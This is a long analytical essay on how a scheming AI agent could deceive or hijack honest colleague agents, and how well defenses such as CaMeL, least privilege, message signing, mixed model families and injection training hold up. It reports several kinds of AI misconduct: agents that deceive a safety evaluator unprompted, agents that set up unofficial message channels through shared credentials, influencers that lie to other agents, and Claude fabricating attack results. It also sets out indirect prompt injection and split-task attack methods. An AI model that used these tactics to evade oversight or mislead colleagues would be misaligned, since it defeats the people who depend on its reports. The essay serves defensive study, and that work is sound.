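Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which an agent writes its whole plan before it reads any data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to open the calendar and send the result to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

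A stricter design uses two models. A privileged model makes the plan and uses the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. For example, if the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a label, and the privileged model works with the label without seeing the address.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program (Tallam and Miller, 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL*). The system tags every piece of data with its origin and limits on its use, and checks those tags against a policy before each tool call.

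These designs block much prompt injection, because an instruction in a document no longer reaches the model that picks the actions. They don't protect against a deceptive task request. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is honest, which Tallam and Miller count among its main gaps. If the schemer is the orchestrator, or if any agent may add to the common task list, the schemer can write the request itself. The designs also don't stop an agent from deferring to a colleague who is entitled to assign work.

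False facts in the shared context are harder to block than orders. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied untrusted text that imitates a trusted record, such as the name of a comment's author. In one demonstration, coding agents including Claude Code and Codex merged malicious code because the description of the change contained harmless text that looked like the result of fetching the code. The agents were still doing the job their user had given them when they reviewed the fake result and approved the real code.

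The same researchers then tested agents based on GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Planted instructions worked in only 0.2% of 935 attacks, even without an added defense, which the researchers credit to the model's training. False data worked in 49.1% of 108 attacks. With the two-model design alone, 25.0% of the false-data attacks still worked. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence (as when an untrusted value determines which branch of a program runs), stopped them all, but the agents then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks.

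| Added defense | False-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits permissions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

Tallam and Miller report a smaller loss in task completion for 2025, with CaMeL completing 67% of AgentDojo tasks under its default policy. The figure deserves some caution because they work for a security company and their citation for it leads to a different paper. They also point out that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

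These defenses may be a particularly bad fit for coding agents. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, adapted Progent, and the central principle of CaMeL, to agents that work by typing shell commands. Neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks on any of the five models they tried. With Progent, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and usefulness fell by 64–75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. Nguyen and colleagues restrict these conclusions to their own adaptations, and they didn't rebuild all of CaMeL. But a single shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a policy that permits the useful commands and forbids the rest, and the 50 agents in the example do this kind of work. The only defense that clearly helped in these tests was training the model itself to resist injection.

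### Limiting each agent's permissions

Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving each program or person only the access that the current task needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that access matters more than instructions here because a warning in a prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's credentials, network connections or tools.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) turns this into a guarantee for chains of delegation. Infrastructure assigns every resource a damage score between 0 and 1, and every agent has a scope and a damage budget. An agent's worst-case reach is then

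{resources in its scope whose damage score ≤ its budget − the budget already spent}.

If an agent can never pass on more scope or budget than it has, both can only stay the same or shrink at each step down the chain. A company can therefore work out beforehand the most that a hijacked subagent could reach directly. This limit is much less reassuring if the schemer is the orchestrator, which starts with the widest scope.

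It also leaves out what other agents do with a hijacked agent's output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad output can spread between agents even when each stays within its permissions. In one test, a planning agent gave a smart-home assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. When an alert came late, the assistant had typically already sent 7 bad commands to a lamp and had 13 more to send. Blocking the planner's faulty output stopped none of the 13 because the assistant had already read the schedule.

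Zhan and colleagues' own system, Airlock, records which agent has read what. It traced the corrupted entry forward and stopped all 13 commands, while an agent that had never read the schedule kept working. In its default mode, Airlock also halted the assistant. A second mode removed only the assistant's control of the lamp, so the assistant kept answering questions from the corrupted schedule. But Airlock acts only after somebody or something raises an alert, and Zhan and colleagues assume that the misbehaving agents don't adapt to avoid it, which is a strong assumption to make about a scheming AI.

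Limited permissions don't fully close any of the four routes, but they reduce what a schemer gains by using one. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested this on six agents that analyzed financial documents. Attacks sent through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time with or without tighter permissions, and the success rate of attacks through documents and other tool results fell only from 43% to 34%. But the tighter permissions stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

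### Authenticating who sent a message

To authenticate messages, a company gives each agent a secret key. The sender's software uses the key to compute a signature for each message, and the recipient's software checks the signature before the language model reads the text. An agent without the orchestrator's key can't produce the orchestrator's signature.

In Paul and Nandy's tests, signing took 3 milliseconds per message and cut the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. It made no difference to attacks through documents or the user's own input. They used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fixed set of attacks. More importantly, their attacker controlled none of the agents. A scheming agent would have a valid key, so the 2.8% figure doesn't show how often its signed messages would succeed.

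Authentication therefore only partly prevents a schemer from exploiting other agents' deference. The schemer can no longer pose as the orchestrator or as a manager who has already approved the work, but it can still make a deceptive request in its own name, write a false note that it is authorized to write, or plant instructions in a file it is allowed to edit. The recipient can use the signature to verify that the message came from the schemer's account, but not that the request is honest. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that agents should treat each other's messages as bounded contributions to the work, not as unverified orders.

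Shared accounts remove even this protection. OpenAI had given many research agents the same credentials for an internal service that supplied software packages, and in May 2026 agents began to use it as a message board, without needing to break in. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after other agents had compromised the service. Within days agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names. Those agents were cooperating knowingly, so this wasn't hijacking, but a scheming agent could have used the same channel. Because the agents shared a credential, it would have been hard to tell from the login alone which of them had written a message.

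Individual keys do make a schemer easier to trace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tagging each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keeping the tag as agents pass it on. An investigator could then trace a false story back to the agent that made it up, which gives a schemer that expects this more reason not to lie.

### Mixing model families

A company can also have one developer's models write code and another's review it, in the hope that a false story that works on one won't work on the other. This makes a trick tuned to one model less reliable, though it closes none of the routes. It helps least with a poisoned record, because any model will probably accept a false record if it has no other source to check it against.

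The benefit depends on how the company arranges the models. Suppose one falls for a certain request 5% of the time and the other 30%. If both have to agree and they err independently, the request succeeds 1.5% of the time. If either can act alone, the schemer asks the weaker one and succeeds 30% of the time, so the company would have been safer with only the stronger model. Differences this large are realistic. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across 19 models, some of them small and old.

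Models from different developers may make similar mistakes rather than independent ones. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all six sometimes mistook forged records for real ones.

Buying agents from several developers also makes it less likely that they all share a hidden goal, but more likely that at least one has such a goal.

Little research directly addresses groups of agents built on different models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that nearly all the agents researchers had built used GPT models, and that attacks between agents had received little study. The size of the drawbacks is also unclear. A company would have to maintain models from several suppliers and might have to give some work to a model that does it less well.

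### What one hijacked agent could still reach

Imagine the company with 50 agents adopts all four measures. Every agent has its own key. Only three of the honest agents can change the servers' access rules, and a reviewer built on another developer's model must approve each change. Agents treat posts on the message board as information and take orders only from the task list.

The schemer files a request with a valid signature to relax one access rule for a load test that nobody has planned. The request is on the task list, so the agent that picks it up treats it as an order. Changing access rules is that agent's job, so its permissions allow the change. If the reviewer agrees, the hijacked agent can relax the rule on any server it manages.

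The deceived agent can't release software or copy a model's parameters, although the relaxed rule might let the schemer do either itself. Other agents then build on the change. One may move a service onto the newly opened server, without breaking any rule, because the configuration allows outside access there. The schemer would have gained much less by deceiving an ordinary coding agent, perhaps a change to that agent's own part of the code, which a reviewer would still have to approve.

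These measures greatly reduce the schemer's odds in the earlier example, where it had a 5% chance of fooling each of the 49 honest agents and fooled at least one about 92% of the time. If only three of those agents are useful to it, its chance of fooling at least one of them is 14%. If a reviewer with its own independent 5% chance of being fooled must also approve the change, the schemer's chance of success drops below 1%.

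The last step depends on where the reviewer gets its facts. A careful reviewer would look for the load test in the company's calendar. If the schemer can write to that calendar, it can enter the test there, and the check will make the reviewer more confident in the lie. At worst, the reviewer approves everything and the figure returns to 14%, whichever developer's model the reviewer runs on. The company would do better to have the reviewer check with a source that the schemer can't edit, such as the person in charge of load tests.

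Human approval can also fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. In Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, coding agents asked users for permission before the harmful step, but explained the step using the same false information that had fooled the agents.

A company can find out how far such a lie would spread by deliberately compromising one agent and testing the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this because tests of single agents can't reliably show how a compromise spreads.

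### Costs and competition

The company could go further and forbid agents to act on any request from another agent. That would stop most deceptive task requests from a scheming agent, but it would also stop most of the cooperation that makes a group of agents useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar tradeoff in their designs, which deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. They think the security justifies this limit for many applications.

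One objection is that companies under competitive pressure won't accept restrictions on their agents. Agents with broad permissions and open communication get more done until something goes wrong. Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computation. By Choi and colleagues' figures, a firm that skipped CaMeL's strict mode would complete more than twice as many tasks as a rival that used it.

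There is less direct evidence about what companies do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one practitioner's summary of a year of internal deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to communicate and delegate so they can work quickly, and it believes this training led some agents to look for unofficial channels. It had also connected its research agents to the package service because some tasks required software packages, and that service became their main route to the internet.

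The objection is stronger against some measures than others. In Paul and Nandy's test, signing, limited permissions and two further defenses together added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, and in Choi and colleagues' test Progent reduced the task completion rate by about five percentage points. Companies could accept those losses even in a close race, though Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that limited permissions may hamper coding agents far more. Complete protection against false data, which a schemer relies on when it lies to its colleagues, would require a larger sacrifice. Competition would therefore tend to leave a company well protected against impostors but poorly protected against a colleague who lies under its own name.

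Serious incidents push developers to tighten controls. OpenAI says its earlier controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Since the Hugging Face attack, it has been restricting network access across its research clusters, and it now requires high-risk code to run inside isolated virtual machines.

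## Whether honest agents can recognize deceptive task requests

A scheming agent that lies under its own name can pass every technical check, so its success depends on whether the honest agent realizes that the stated reason for the task is false. The honest agent may have no way to check that reason, or the request may be one part of a harmful plan whose parts each look harmless on their own.

### Reasons that an agent can't check

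An honest agent can catch a lie only if the lie conflicts with something the agent can observe. Suppose a scheming AI asks the agent to open a server on Thursday because an outside auditor needs access. If the agent can't see the auditor's schedule or contact anyone who can, it can't tell a true request from a false one. Greater intelligence doesn't help much, because the agent has little evidence except how often such requests are lies.

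Many ordinary requests rest on claims the recipient can't check, such as what a manager said in a meeting or what is stored in a system the recipient can't open. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they add to this problem because the agent can check less.

An agent that refused every request it couldn't verify would mostly be refusing honest ones. If one request in 1,000 is deceptive, an agent that flags 90% of deceptive requests and 2% of honest ones will flag about 21 requests in every 1,000, and on average fewer than one of those will be deceptive. An operator who saw more than 20 false alarms for every real one might well tell the agent to be less suspicious.

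### Harmful plans in harmless parts

A request can also be accurate in every detail and still serve a harmful plan, because the requester leaves out what the result is for. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) is an early experimental study of this. Its main result, mentioned earlier, was that a strict, capable model and a lax, weak one produced vulnerable code far more often together than either did alone.

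In the formal description by Jones and colleagues, an adversary has a set of models and a test for whether an output is harmful in the way it wants. In each round, the adversary looks at everything the models have produced so far, picks a model and writes a prompt. It wins if some output passes the test within a fixed number of rounds. The adversary never has to break a model's safeguards. The researchers point out that a perfectly aligned model can therefore help cause harm without producing anything malicious itself.

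The test used 100 programming problems, each paired with three possible security flaws. The capable model wrote working code without being told about any flaw, and the weak model then added one. To check that the combination mattered, single models were also tested on both steps. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded this way and Llama 2 70B rarely did, so the adversary needed to combine a capable model with a willing one, not just split the task. Some combinations helped much less. Mixtral, for example, succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The problems were artificial, and the results were judged by GPT-4 rather than human security experts.

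A person had worked out how to split those tasks, but in other experiments a weak model did this itself. It proposed harmless tasks related to the harmful one, a stronger model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. A schemer might therefore be able to come up with useful requests for agents more capable than itself.

A schemer is willing to do harm but relies on its honest colleagues for everything else it needs. If all 50 agents are copies of one model, the colleagues add no new abilities, but they still have permissions and time that the schemer lacks. More capable honest agents may also be more useful to the schemer. Four of the five weak models succeeded most often when paired with the most capable Claude model.

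When an honest agent receives only one part of such a plan, that part may contain no sign of deception. Somebody has to see several parts together to detect the plan. Anderson reported that monitoring each agent separately fails against this kind of attack, and he writes that every current monitoring protocol he knows of monitors agents separately. He adds that stricter filters, which block all questions on the most dangerous subjects, may leave other subjects open to the same approach. A request to relax an access rule would probably not trigger a filter for biological weapons.

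### The GTG-1002 campaign

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign combined both methods, although the deceivers were human. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies GTG-1002 as a group sponsored by the Chinese state and describes how it used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

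Claude's training discourages it from helping with attacks, so the operators began by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convincing it that it was doing defensive testing. Such firms do attack their clients' systems with permission, and Claude would have struggled to check from inside a conversation whether the supposed clients had agreed.

The operators then divided the attack into harmless-looking subtasks. According to Anthropic, the Claude instances that carried them out had no access to the wider malicious context. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in mainly to make important decisions, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in, and which data to take.

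Using unwitting tools made extra work for the group. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. A schemer could have the same problem with its helpers, which wouldn't know enough about the real plan to tell which mistakes mattered.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic could see requests from all the instances, and at the peak there were thousands, several per second. A scheming AI that needed other agents' help with only three small tasks would leave much less activity to notice. But it would also start with less authority than GTG-1002, whose operators were Claude's users and therefore among its principals. This evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude.

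### Agents with instructions to deceive

Smith and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether agents recognize manipulation by other agents. They instructed one agent, the influencer, to persuade, deceive or coerce a second agent, the target. The settings were the three reviews described earlier, a negotiation over a meeting time, and the joint research project. The three reviews and the negotiation produced over 52,000 usable transcripts. In those four settings, the influencers ran on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot, and the targets ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B.

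In the reviews, instructions to deceive raised approval rates the most. Instructions to persuade raised them by 19 points, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim, even though the researchers had forbidden the persuaders to make things up. Without those transcripts, the increase was still about 18 points, so honest-looking arguments can also get a bad proposal approved.

The targets recognized threats much more readily than lies. When a target rejected a proposal after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time, and no target gave a threat as its reason for approving. Smith and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to open pressure offers little assurance that it will resist deception.

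The two settings without an overseer more closely resemble the situation of a scheming coding agent, which has no authority over its colleagues. In the negotiation, two assistants arranged a one-hour meeting between two team leads, with eight possible slots. Each assistant could see only its own user's calendar. Each user's favorite slot was already booked on the other's calendar, and exactly one slot suited both. When both assistants negotiated fairly, they almost always found an acceptable compromise, and the influencer got its user's favorite slot only 2.7% of the time.

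The researchers then told the influencer to hold out for the favorite slot. When they allowed only honest persuasion, it got the slot in 36% of runs, and 35% ended without a meeting. When they allowed it to lie, it got the slot in 70% of runs, and 13% ended without a meeting. With threats, it got the slot in 54% of runs, and 45% ended without a meeting, but those negotiations had a shorter time limit, so the results aren't directly comparable.

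The targets differed greatly in how often they gave the influencer its favorite slot:

| Target | Fair negotiation | Influencer told to persuade | Influencer free to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 47% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 62% | 84% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never gave in to persuasion. It offered a compromise in 94% of those runs, and most of them ended without a meeting because the influencer wouldn't accept one. But in more than half of the runs where the influencer could lie, it gave up an hour its user had already booked. One explanation is that an agent can weigh an argument against its user's interests but can't check a claim about a calendar it can't see. That may not be the whole explanation, because influencers allowed to lie did at least as well when the graders found no false claim as when they found one. Smith and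 colleagues therefore don't attribute the gain to the lies themselves.

The research project tested persuasion alone. Two agents worked on weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of training a strong model with the help of a weaker one. One agent, the influencer, had secret orders to draw its partner away from the partner's assigned idea. It couldn't message the partner directly, so it had to rely on the findings it posted on their forum. The researchers told the influencer not to make up facts, and they didn't warn the partner that the influencer might have another aim.

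The two agents took turns for 16 sessions. A language model then read the target's work and judged whether it had moved substantially toward the influencer's idea. The rate of such changes rose by 21 points, mostly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate by more than 62 points when its target ran on the same model, while GPT-5.4 and three other influencers had little or no clear effect.

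Fabrication was rare in this setting. The influencer's posts hid its purpose by looking like ordinary research. A schemer could waste honest agents' time in the same way without telling a factual lie, so fact-checking would be a poor defense.

Repeated contact also seemed to help the influencer. With one pair of models, 20% of targets changed direction over eight sessions and 64% over 16, although the eight-session version had only 15 runs and these influencers had a list of persuasion techniques. A schemer that worked with the same agents for weeks would have many more chances to influence them, but they would have more time to notice that its advice kept turning out badly.

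### One liar among four sources

Honest agents can do better when several sources describe the same facts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted "scouts" whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable.

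The researchers compared the models with two simple rules. One rule averages all the reports and ignores contradictions. The other stops using a scout's reports once contradictions with two other scouts identify it as the liar. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy on routes fell to 0.62, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. In all four scenarios Anthropic tried, newer models generally closed more of the gap between trusting everyone and knowing who the liar was.

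The overlap made the liar detectable because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. The scheduling assistants had no second source of information about the other user's calendar. A schemer can choose what to lie about, and it would do best to lie about facts that no other agent reports on. It may also need to lie only once, whereas the model in Anthropic's test had at least ten decisions in which to learn whom to trust.

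How a company arranges its honest agents therefore matters more than how many it has. Forty-nine agents that each see a different part of the codebase may protect less well against a lie than four that all see the same part.

A second experiment in the same article is relevant to plans split into harmless parts. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for instance in hiring or investment. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among individual members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups built on other models did so 17–36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

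If a scheming AI divided a harmful plan among several agents, the evidence of it would be scattered in much the same way. One agent would know that it had widened an account's access, and another that it had opened a server. Each would have to realize that its small fact might matter and mention it, and the others would have to take it seriously. Most of the models Anthropic tested were bad at this even when researchers put them in a discussion for that purpose. Coding agents working on separate tasks may never have such a discussion.

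Training agents to be more suspicious in general would help against a lying scout but not in the group task, where the agents have to believe a single member who disagrees with everyone else. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust depend on circumstances. Courts, for example, discount the testimony of people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents have no such arrangements yet, and an agent often has "no colleague who remembers them." A company could keep a record of how often each agent's claims turn out to be true. This would help against a careless agent, but a schemer could build an excellent record by telling the truth until a lie was worth telling.

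### Whether detection keeps pace with deception

Anthropic's results suggest that newer models are better at detecting lies. But every model faced the same scripted liar, whereas a scheming AI in a real company might be as new as the agents around it. The results therefore don't show whether detection improves as fast as deception.

Smith and colleagues did use capable models on both sides, but their results don't settle the matter either. They found no clear ranking of the models as persuaders, because a model that did well in one setting often did badly in another. They also chose the target models partly for engaging consistently with the scenarios, and two of the three were fairly small. None of these studies paired liars and listeners from several successive model generations, which would be more informative.

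A schemer has to keep its story consistent, which gets harder as more agents compare what it has told them, and more capable models will probably be better at spotting contradictions. But a more capable schemer should also be better at judging what its target can't verify. It can prepare a single request carefully, while an honest agent has to judge every request it gets and still finish its own work.

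Better reasoning will probably help honest agents most against lies that conflict with something they can see, but it can't replace missing information. So a company that wants detection to improve along with its models needs sources the schemer can't edit, and a person or system that reviews related requests together.

An honest agent can also protect itself without deciding whether a request is honest, by asking what would happen if the stated reason were false. Opening an empty test server to an auditor for an hour would do little harm even if the auditor didn't exist, so the agent can go ahead. Opening a server that holds customer data could do great harm, so the agent should first get confirmation from someone other than the requester. This would limit false alarms to the few requests where a mistake could do great harm. It works less well when a harmful plan is split into several requests,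 because each one may seem to risk little harm.

### From instructed liars to a real schemer

The influencers in Smith and colleagues' study deceived because they were prompted to. This makes little difference to the target, which reads the same words whether the influencer was instructed to lie or has a hidden goal. It matters much more for estimates of how often and how well a schemer would lie.

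A schemer has more to lose than these influencers did. They could try again after a rejection, and being caught in a lie had no consequences for them beyond that task. A schemer that expected its colleagues to report it would probably choose its attempts more carefully, so a company should expect far fewer attempts than the experiments involved, and probably less clumsy ones.

In other respects, the results may understate the danger. Safety training made some influencers refuse their instructions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. A schemer wouldn't refuse for that reason. After each run, the researchers asked the influencer whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged its false claims every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 18% of the time, though some of the claims Claude didn't acknowledge may have been honest mistakes. Asking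 the requester directly might therefore expose some instructed liars, but a schemer has a strong reason to deny lying. The models may also have suspected they were being tested, which could have made them more or less cautious.

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, gives some evidence about whether models deceive each other without being instructed to. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B in two games. One was based on cheap talk, a model from economics in which an adviser can say anything without penalty and a listener then acts. The listener's payoff is −(a − θ)², where a is its action and θ is the true state of the world. The adviser's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is its bias, so the two want different actions. A listener that knew the bias could discount the advice.

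In Pham's version, a consultant recommended one of two restaurants to a tourist who wanted authentic food. The consultant knew that the less authentic one would pay it a 20% commission. When the tourist fully trusted the consultant and both could see their past dealings, three of the four models recommended the less authentic restaurant in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. When models chose to mislead the tourist, they succeeded 95–100% of the time.

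In the other game, a model that knew it was misaligned faced a safety evaluation by another AI and could either confess or deceive the evaluator. All four models chose to deceive the evaluator every time, even when nobody told them to. Three of them fooled it in every run.

These results are stronger evidence than Smith and colleagues' that models are inclined to deceive, but only in games that rewarded deception. Pham told the model in the second game that it was misaligned, so it may only have been acting out that role. The listeners and evaluators ran on GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, and newer models might have been harder to fool. The deceivers also had no reason to protect a goal after the game ended, whereas a schemer would have to keep the other agents' trust for the next request.

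## Whether agents can be made to ignore planted instructions

A scheming agent can write an instruction into a file or web page that a colleague will read, instead of making the request openly. The colleague may then carry out the instruction while doing another job. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the hostile text into the conversation with the model. Developers have spent several years training models to resist both. The best models now ignore nearly all planted instructions in tests, but those tests rarely involve an attacker who works alongside the agent.

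### The confused deputy

Suppose an honest coding agent has to fix a failing test. It opens the project's setup notes, and the software around the model adds them to the same stream of text as the task. The notes include an instruction to install a certain package first and another, which the schemer added, to turn off the login check on a server. Both are in plain English, and neither comes from the agent's user. The agent should follow the first, because it helps with the task, and ignore the second.

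Developers can't solve the problem by training agents to ignore every instruction in a document, because setup notes, bug reports and manuals are full of instructions that users want agents to follow. The agent has to infer from wording, position and context which text has authority and how far that authority extends, and the attacker has written some of the text it is judging.

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy called a program that someone tricks into misusing its own permissions a "confused deputy". For example, a shared program might have permission to write to a company's billing records. A user without that permission tells the program to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the program overwrites the records. This happens because the program acts on authority from both its owner and its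 user without keeping track of which authority allows which action.

An AI agent can be a confused deputy too, and the problem is harder to fix because a language model has no certain way to identify whose wishes a sentence expresses. The security company Irregular describes agents with access to internal data or tools as "strategically positioned pivot points" for an attacker, who can redirect them to reach resources that the attacker can't reach directly.

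Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of this danger for language models in 2023. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits their work and an earlier paper by Perez and Ribeiro with formally distinguishing direct from indirect injection.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to improve the model's guess by training it to rank instructions by source. The software around the model labels each passage as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers then create training conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model earns reward for writing the summary and loses reward for forwarding anything. Other conversations contain instructions that fit the user's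 request, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse them all. Wallace and colleagues published a recipe for this kind of training in 2024.

Some companies also mark untrusted text more clearly, which Microsoft calls "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The marks help the model guess correctly, but they don't stop it from acting on a wrong guess, unlike the designs described earlier that keep untrusted text away from the model that uses the tools.

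How well the training works depends on which attacks developers use, and adding more doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

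The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried three attacks that neither version had seen. They used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the original model. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one in 11. The larger collection also gave the weaker defense in two of the three other set-ups. The researchers blame this at least partly on tools that find a trick that works and then reword it thousands of times. They think the model then learns to resist a few tricks thoroughly but stays open to others.

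The PIPETTE system rewards its attack tool for finding techniques it hasn't used before, and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks on the AgentDojo tasks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

The retrained model also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, 65% against 62%. Many defenses do badly on this measure, because an agent can resist injection by giving up whenever it reads something suspicious. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE under one attack, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16% of the time. A schemer that only wanted to stop another agent from finishing a security review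 could therefore succeed even if the filter blocked its instructions.

PIPETTE's check should work best against instructions unrelated to the user's request. A scheming colleague would probably plant an instruction that looks like part of the job, such as a change to an access rule in the notes for a task about access rules.

OpenAI has automated the search for weaknesses on a larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against opponents that are also improving. OpenAI wants to find and fix vulnerabilities this way before it deploys a model widely. It says its latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the tests to reveal much.

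### What retrying and adapting do to a good average

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with strong prompt injections. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

If every attempt had an independent chance p of success, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts weren't independent. Presumably the attacker never succeeded against some targets and succeeded quickly against others. A schemer that knows which of its colleagues' tasks are most vulnerable could therefore succeed much more often than the average suggests.

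Real attackers also adapt to how the agent responds, whereas a fixed test contains only attacks written in advance, often for older models. Dziemian and colleagues point to adaptive attacks that easily got past defenses whose reported attack success rate was 0%. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says fixed tests create a false sense of security. He describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which people attacked agents from ten leading developers, succeeded against every one and caused a policy violation about once every 25 chats.

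A recent example is Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it, and no prompt injection succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack designed for this target and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) notes that Rehberger's sample was small and that he never told the agent to do anything harmful, so the attack could have succeeded even if the agent ignored every planted order. Choi and colleagues' forged records worked similarly.

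### Success rates in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues organized the largest published competition on indirect injection, with support from the main AI developers and from government institutes in the UK and the US. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents handled email, edited code or operated a computer through its screen. Each attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and not mention it in its final answer to the user.

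The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, which may have affected the results.

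Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and followed it with a public bug bounty on commercial agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark that gives the attacker 15 attempts. Anthropic published results from a July 2026 version in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes many of those results. In December, Gray Swan released newer results in a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* summarized them.

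| Published | Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
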